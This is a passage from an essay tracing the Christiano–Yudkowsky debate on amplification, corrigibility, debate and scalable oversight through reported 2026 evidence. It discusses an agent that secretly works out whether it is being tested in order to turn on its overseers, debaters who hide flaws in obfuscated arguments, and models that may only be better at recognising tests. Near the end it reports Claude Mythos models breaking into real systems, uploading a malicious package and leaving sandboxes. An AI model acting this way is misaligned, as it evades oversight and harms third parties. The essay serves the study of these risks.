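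The first part of Christiano's answer was informed oversight, a topic MIRI's machine learning agenda had taken from him. It would use a smarter overseer with access to the AI's internal workings to recognise when the AI had chosen an action for a harmful side effect. For example, the AI might share part of its network with a model trained to explain its actions. The second part was to look for situations in which the AI was especially likely to behave badly, or for proof that it would not. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He said that if either turned out to be impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

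The smarter overseer has to come from amplification, so this answer works only if Yudkowsky's objection about the bureaucracy fails. Each overseer is built from the previous round's assistants, so the proposal is not circular, but a hidden flaw that one overseer misses becomes part of the next overseer.

### The price of checking a million predictors

Yudkowsky also worked out the resources needed for a scheme that Christiano had once suggested for getting honest imitations out of untrusted AIs. Researchers would train a million different predictors of what a human worker would write, hoping that at least one aimed only to predict faithfully. Where the predictors disagreed, the researchers would ask a real human and mark down those that did worse.

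A dishonest predictor has to give its harmful messages some chance of being sent. Yudkowsky supposed that the bureaucracy sends a quadrillion messages and that an attack needs to target only a billion of them. The dishonest predictor then has to move only a millionth of its probability from genuine messages to fake ones. Each time a real human writes a genuine message as a check, the dishonest predictor will have given it 0.999999 times the probability that an honest predictor did. Each check therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the dishonest predictor by 0.999999, and a million checks multiply them by 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37 (1/e).

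Seven million checks give odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the dishonest predictor, since e^7 is roughly 1,100. But with a million predictors, some can gamble. If a million people each guess ten coin flips, about a thousand will get them all right, and a predictor that gambled this way and won would gain an advantage of about 1,000 to 1. Cancelling that advantage takes another seven million checks, for a total of 14 million. Each check is a day of someone's thinking, so 14 million checks take about 38,000 years of work. Yudkowsky suspected, but was not sure, that this much work would remove only one dishonest predictor.

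Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough. He gave no derivation, and called the question a tricky mathematical problem of a kind that people are good at solving. He agreed that fully running a million predictors would make the plan unworkable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would too, because an aligned system had to be competitive. But Yudkowsky would have considered a slowdown of about twenty to one.

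By then Christiano had mostly given up on such ensembles, partly because he thought a million predictors would be too few. He now preferred to verify a system's behaviour or make its workings transparent. Yudkowsky's arithmetic therefore counts against a method Christiano was already abandoning, and has little bearing on the ones he had moved to.

### "Procrastinating on the key difficulties"

Yudkowsky concluded that Christiano's proposal would not produce an aligned AGI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, and admitted that he could not point to any MIRI paper that would align an AGI either.

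Christiano accepted that most of the difficulties were real but repeated his view, from the discussion of Dewey's review, that MIRI's approach faced them too. Work on decision theory or logical uncertainty therefore looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought the main way agent foundations could do more than postpone them was if its supporters planned to build AGI without large-scale machine learning. He considered that a serious handicap, and would accept it only after becoming quite pessimistic about attacking the difficulties directly, which researchers had hardly tried.

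A commenter replied that Soares expected an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, to combine ordinary machine learning with components unlike anything in use at the time. That falls between Christiano's two options. The commenter thought the two sides disagreed less about how much agent foundations would help than about how hard the central difficulties would be with the machine learning tools of 2018. Theoretical work is an unnecessary delay if those tools are nearly adequate, but if they are hopeless, even slow theoretical work may be better than working on the problem directly.

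The commenter quoted an analogy with evolution from Yudkowsky's interview with Sam Harris to show how hard Yudkowsky expected it to be. Natural selection shaped humans only for spreading copies of their genes, but humans did not end up with that as their goal. They have many smaller goals of their own and use contraception. Yudkowsky expected that, under any existing training method, a system optimised for X until it became generally intelligent would likewise not have X as its explicit goal.

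Christiano thought the analogy showed that the problem exists but gave little evidence of how hard it is. Evolution did nothing to prevent such failures, whereas a developer would at least train the AI on cases where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or where the AI seems to be unobserved. Developers could also use an AI nearly as intelligent as the one in training to help oversee it. He compared training for corrigibility to breeding animals for docility, which he thought much easier than breeding them to care about one precise thing. He saw a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with existing methods.

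The commenter agreed that evolution's lack of any attempt weakens the analogy. In a more recent debate, Harms returned to this point in *Max Harms's Shortform*, calling the analogy informative in some ways but of limited value because evolution "wasn't trying". The comparison with breeding is also limited, because the animals remain far less intelligent than their breeders. Domestication therefore does not show whether docility would survive in a creature that could outwit its breeder.

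### Squiggles and deference

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued again later in 2018, under an FAQ that Alex Zhu had written about Christiano's agenda. Yudkowsky thought Christiano reasoned as though training a system for X produced a system that does X. He expected a system that mostly does X but has "squiggles", unintended quirks like those that make an image classifier mislabel a slightly altered photograph that looks ordinary to a person. He argued that an AGI would run into its own quirks because it would search hard for unusual plans, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

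Christiano wanted to exclude only catastrophic failures, those nobody could recover from even if they happened in a laboratory. The system did not have to match its training target exactly, because developers could correct ordinary errors by retraining on the inputs that caused them, and it could keep a very wide margin around catastrophic failures. His plan therefore requires that keeping this margin does not make the task much harder, and that developers can tell a system that keeps it from one that would fail in some rare case.

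One commenter doubted that a margin like this could be separated from the rest of the work. If people use an AI for something as large as preventing nuclear war, many small decisions that all err in the same direction could add up to a catastrophe, even though none looks dangerous by itself.

Yudkowsky's other main argument was about corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. He granted that it probably has a fairly simple core, simpler than the whole of human values, but thought training was very unlikely to find it because deference is "anti-natural" for a capable mind. He compared a corrigible mind to a superintelligence that believes 51 (3 × 17) is prime. He thought such a mind could exist and could even be simple to describe. But everything else it knew about arithmetic would conflict with the belief, so it would have to keep refusing to learn the truth or to fix that refusal,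 while improving in every other way. Training on examples of what people think would follow if 51 were prime would not produce such a mind.

Yudkowsky thought deference was awkward in the same way, since almost any detailed way of thinking leads a sufficiently capable agent away from it. A person of average intelligence might be brought up to defer to aliens who eat babies, but he found it hard to imagine that deference lasting once the person understood the aliens completely and could rewrite their own mind.

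The example of 51 is clearer as an illustration than as an argument. The belief is false, so learning more arithmetic undermines it. Deference is a disposition and cannot be false in that way, so the comparison works only if better reasoning about one's own goals undermines deference in much the same way. Yudkowsky said he was reporting an intuition that was hard to convey.

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be asking whether an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation would stay corrigible in a new one. Christiano said his own plan did not depend on this. Overseers would keep testing and retraining each model as its situation changed. He was asking how much larger a model must be to stay corrigible on every input while also doing its job, and whether people could combine agents without introducing new incorrigible behaviour.

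Another participant worried about an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on behaving corrigibly and secretly uses the other 1% to work out whether it is being tested and whether to turn on its overseers. Such an agent would do well in training. Christiano regarded this as the standard threat and listed three defences.

- Adversarial training, in which another system searches for inputs that would provoke bad behaviour, with access to the agent's internal state.
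- Verification, which checks the agent's behaviour on whole ranges of inputs at once.
- Interpretability, which looks for the hidden reasoning directly. Training preserves only what improves performance, so any such reasoning should be tied to parts of the network that do useful work, which gives researchers somewhere to look.

He argued only that nobody had shown these three must fail, not that any of them was sure to succeed. According to AI Impacts, he was still optimistic about all three in the later interview, and MIRI was still pessimistic.

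### How far apart they were

Yudkowsky also distrusted the recursion itself. Engineers build aeroplanes by learning aerodynamics, not by breeding birds and joining them into flocks large enough to carry passengers. He argued that if people could inspect small steps of thought and tell which ones add up to an aligned intelligence, they would already know enough to build one directly.

Christiano largely agreed. He said that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without the recursion, though it would need vast computing power, and he called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. Similarly, in Go, the search would play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and training on its results makes strong play possible with much less. By his account, then, repeated distillation makes a safe method efficient enough to compete, but someone has to find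 a safe method first. He guessed that about half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was over how hard it is to find one, and the other half over whether anything like existing training methods could guarantee good behaviour in the worst case.

Yudkowsky also expected any such scheme to fail on its early attempts, and understood Christiano to be allowing about six months of extra work to get it right. He cited generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks learn by competing, as a comparison, and suggested that they would have worked on the first try if the world were as forgiving as Christiano imagined. Christiano answered that they more or less had, on the same night their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, thought of them over drinks.

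Christiano said the scheme did not have to work the first time. Researchers could test it on smaller systems whose failures would do little harm, and keep improving it as AI was scaled up. He compared this to writing an encryption library, which takes a lot of work to get right but can then stay secure against faster computers if users raise a security setting. Testing on small systems works as long as they fail in the same ways as large ones, but an AI that behaves well only until it is capable enough to take control would pass every small-scale test.

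Christiano gave more than a 1/3 chance that alignment is a task of this kind, where a solution keeps working as AI improves, and he took Yudkowsky to be giving more than a 90% chance that it is not. Christiano's estimate still allowed that alignment would more likely than not need continual extra work, and he said he took that possibility seriously. But he did not think their main disagreement depended on it. He wrote that even if Yudkowsky convinced him completely on this point, he would still be far from thinking that MIRI's public position was the right response.

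## What later research and events showed, 2019 to 2026

In 2018, Christiano hoped to see good demonstrations within one to two years that people with moderate training could divide up a task like Yudkowsky's example, inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He did not expect the demonstrations to be complete. They might use machine learning for the small pieces, but then the hardest tasks would have to wait for much better models. Alternatively, an ordinary person could stand in for each part of the reasoning, and the team would spell out a part in full only when someone challenged it.

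Two years later a reader of *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano was happy with the progress overall but said it was "much slower than I had hoped". The work had moved to physics problems, which he considered easier than the original example but thought posed much the same difficulties. The delay had changed his views mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, though he accepted that others might conclude differently. He invited the reader to come back in a year and to count a lack of progress on these easier problems as further evidence.

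In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described an obstacle to debate in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*. Debate is a relative of amplification in which two AIs argue about a question and a human judges. The judge does not have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step that a person can check. But a dishonest debater can build a false argument with so many steps that nobody, including the honest debater, can find the faulty one. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of a hundred steps, each step looks 99% likely to be right, and the honest debater cannot show the judge which one is wrong.

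Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offer a partial fix in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater breaks the claim into steps, and the other assigns each step a probability instead of having to find the flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the main answer does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and nobody knows how many real questions meet that condition.

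In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to Christiano's induction, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. They had language models play four oversight games and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger. (In chess, the better player scores about ten points out of eleven at that gap.) The estimate was 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. Even at the debate rate, three such steps in a row would all succeed only about 14% of the time (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52). Each step is safer if it is smaller, but a developer then needs more steps.

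Christiano had expected his approach to produce either a working method or a clear reason why no method can work. So far, research on debate has produced a clear reason why the simplest version fails and a fix that depends on an untested condition.

### Learning from weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to their disagreement in June 2022. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky argued that researchers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thought that with unlimited retries they would eventually work out which ideas were sound, as in other sciences. But researchers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope the result carries over to dangerous ones. He expected many of the problems to appear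 only once a system was dangerous.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that there is a first critical try but disputed that researchers can learn little before it. They can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and try to meet standards of interpretability that are still out of reach. But nothing forces them to succeed. An aeroplane that does not fly is useless, but a company can build AGI without solving alignment, and it has no clear way to tell which small failures resemble the large one. Christiano thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not that much harder scientifically.

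He also developed his comparison with breeding. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he expected it to break down only once abilities were far above present human levels. This partly answers the objection that animals never outwit their breeders, because in his version the breeders improve too. His argument still assumes that each generation of breeders can tell real friendliness from a good imitation.

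Yudkowsky saw some value in experiments on weak systems. In 2020 OpenAI researchers trained a model to write summaries that people would like, and measured how far they could push it towards predicted approval before the summaries got worse. According to a comment on *What just happened*, Yudkowsky was happy that they had foreseen the breakdown and then measured it, which he called unprecedented at the time. But he objects that lessons from such experiments may not carry over to a system that understands the experiment.

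### Why MIRI stopped

In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that a line of research it had begun in 2017, and had mostly kept private, had largely failed. MIRI gave up on that research but continued its separate work on agent foundations.

In January 2024 the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy first, communications second and research third. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It said it would keep funding some technical alignment research, but had become more pessimistic that such work would have time to succeed unless policy created more time. Later that year it wound down its agent foundations programme. The research continued outside MIRI, and in 2026 Ngo counted Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both formerly of MIRI, among a handful of people making very important progress on it.

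MIRI's stated reason for stopping the work in 2024 was that time is short, which is different from saying that the theory is intractable. That reason would no longer apply if AGI turned out to be fifty years away, though intractability would still be a reason to stop. But time would not have been too short if the theory had been advancing quickly enough, so MIRI's decision implies that progress had been slow compared with progress in AI. It does not imply that Christiano had been right to call the work a way of deferring the hard problems.

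The decision is also relevant to Daniel Dewey's 2017 estimate of 10%, which assumed that the research would mature. MIRI now doubted that it would mature in time.

MIRI's new strategy still depended on the old technical argument. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* pointed out that a treaty is more likely if technical experts support it. They would have to agree that the risk is real, and also believe that an indefinite worldwide halt is a better plan than trying hard to align AI. Anyone who shares Christiano's view that researchers can learn from weaker systems has a reason to prefer trying to align AI.

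### Ngo's retrospectives

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published two retrospectives on the field. In the first he defended MIRI's original ambition. Alignment researchers want their work to hold in conditions very different from those they can test, and he thought that deep scientific theories have a record of doing this while engineering on existing models does not. He considered agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently aims at such a theory.

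Wei Dai replied that Ngo was too kind to MIRI. Dai wrote that for years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. A larger grant from Open Philanthropy in 2016, Dai argued, would have paid for an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited a version from around 2013 and Jessica Taylor's recollection that MIRI had been recruiting for a serious push towards AGI, and said that Dai had found no clear retraction until much later. Dai added that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards an AGI limited to particular tasks. Another commenter doubted the claim because Yudkowsky has said he already thought the situation was hopeless in 2015.

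Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how far this plan had guided MIRI. He also argued that the plan would fail gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theory, and a team stuck on that step would do little harm. Dai's evidence is a reason to distrust MIRI's strategic judgement, but it does little to show whether the theory would help somebody else align an AI.

Vladimir Slepnev was an early contributor to agent foundations, and a paper on how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other credits him with its main result. He did not see much connection between this research and aligning the AIs now in development. He found it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy, but he disliked overselling it. His judgement carries some weight because he had no obvious motive to play the work down.

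Another commenter asked why a theory as powerful as the one Ngo hoped for would not also help people build more capable AI. Ngo believed that agent foundations favours alignment over capabilities much more than other research does, but conceded that his argument still had this gap.

In the second retrospective, part of *What just happened*, Ngo judged that events had vindicated Christiano's forecast of prosaic AGI, since AI had come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He also judged that Christiano had been right to expect more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. But by 2017 MIRI's staff had also come to expect AGI to resemble machine learning, so the forecast's success does not settle whether such a system can be aligned without a deeper theory.

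Ngo thought Christiano had not found a research strategy that matched the forecast. Ngo broadly agreed with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the assistants. He thought debate was the only method in this family with substantial theoretical results, and he saw no major insight in those results either.

Ngo also thought that Christiano's 2016 essay had overlooked the possibility that researchers could let others build neural networks without a theory of intelligence, then use such a theory to align them. The essay had contrasted aligning prosaic AGI with understanding intelligence, as if the only use for that understanding were to build a different kind of AI from scratch. Ngo attributed the oversight to treating "build AGI" and "align AGI" as separate steps, when in practice developers apply alignment methods throughout training. He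 is now excited about agent foundations because of this third option.

This approach resembles the mixture of machine learning and new components that Soares reportedly expected in 2018, so MIRI had not overlooked it entirely. It is also demanding, because the theory has to apply to networks that a search produced. In this respect it is close to the prediction argument for the research, which Vanessa Kosoy called too ambitious. Influencing training would be easier than analysing a finished network, but Ngo has not yet shown how the theory would guide training.

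### What prosaic research produced

The main product of Christiano's years at OpenAI was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rather than iterated amplification. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on RLHF. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Its supporters justified it as a first step towards overseeing systems more capable than people. Ngo replies that the next step largely never came, and that RLHF helped turn language models into popular products.

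Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo cited an OpenAI study in which people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Barnes pointed out that OpenAI had trained the small model on the preferences of the same people who judged it. Ngo later conceded that correcting for this might greatly shrink the small model's advantage.

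The fullest defence of the prosaic approach came from Sam Marks, who leads research on scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at Anthropic. Marks thought researchers were right to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first, because if they skipped it and debate seemed to work, they could not tell whether the debating helped or only the human feedback that went into it.

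He described the plan as a sequence of AI systems, each of which must fail to take over and must help developers make the next one safe. To help, a system has to be good at safety work and must not sabotage it. This is a weaker requirement than Christiano's original induction, in which every assistant had to be aligned, because the first condition allows a system that would take over if it could.

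Ngo objected that developers have no solid measure of how close a system is to taking over, so they can go on believing that the plan works until it fails. He suggested a stricter test, that an AI should not gain more power for itself than people gain by using it, but admitted that control would be hard to define. Marks had pointed out that current systems could do great damage but mostly do not, and that they still write out much of their reasoning in readable language. Ngo attributed most of this to luck, and Marks agreed that it was important to separate luck from the effects of safety research.

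Another participant questioned whether altruistic researchers need to work on visible failures. AI companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that customers and politicians notice, so these researchers might do more good by spending the early years on problems that are harder to see. This argument for theory does not depend on MIRI's picture of intelligence. Someone replied that a failure can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not obvious enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution.

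### Evidence from the models of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

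The incidents fit Yudkowsky's "X and only X" problem well. Training had made the models good at breaking into systems but had not reliably kept them from also doing harmful things. But the incidents were failures of the kind Christiano expected developers to find and correct, not the work of an agent that behaves perfectly while secretly looking for a chance to misbehave.

Christiano himself did not find them reassuring. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, published in September 2026, he wrote that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought public evidence from recent incidents suggested that this was no longer only a theoretical possibility. He put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He also thought that once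 AI fully automates AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. That would leave much less time for learning from weaker systems, which his 2022 argument relied on. He did not address Ngo's criticisms in the statement.

In November Anthropic released results for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Its testers placed models in a sandbox, a closed environment, with deliberate gaps and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

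Someone on Christiano's side can read this as trial and error working, because developers saw a serious failure and a later, more capable model showed it about a twelfth as often. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view will ask whether the model became safer or only better at recognising tests. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 92% of scenarios and behaved perfectly in those, but left the sandbox in 39% of the rest, as Mythos 5 did, it would leave in 3.1% of all scenarios. Nothing shows that this happened, and a real improvement would produce the same figure. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to know what the model does when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or to see its reasons directly.

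Interpretability has made some progress on the second of these. It was one of the three defences Christiano listed in 2018. A commenter on *What just happened* cited Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Researchers found that a part of the network they associate with concealed or deceptive actions was active while the model wrote a line that activated an exploit. Another commenter offered to bet at nine to one that, in hindsight, no technique of this period would have come close to detecting deception reliably. Such methods can detect a model that is explicitly thinking about deceiving someone, but may miss one that has deceived itself.

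None of these results tests the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about, one capable enough to prevent people from correcting it. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until it could prevent correction, and would have different options afterwards. People discovered the break-ins, studied them and went on to train other models, which both men expected to be possible while AI is weak enough to correct. Christiano's approach needs the failure rate to fall in weaker models, but a falling rate is also consistent with Yudkowsky's argument.
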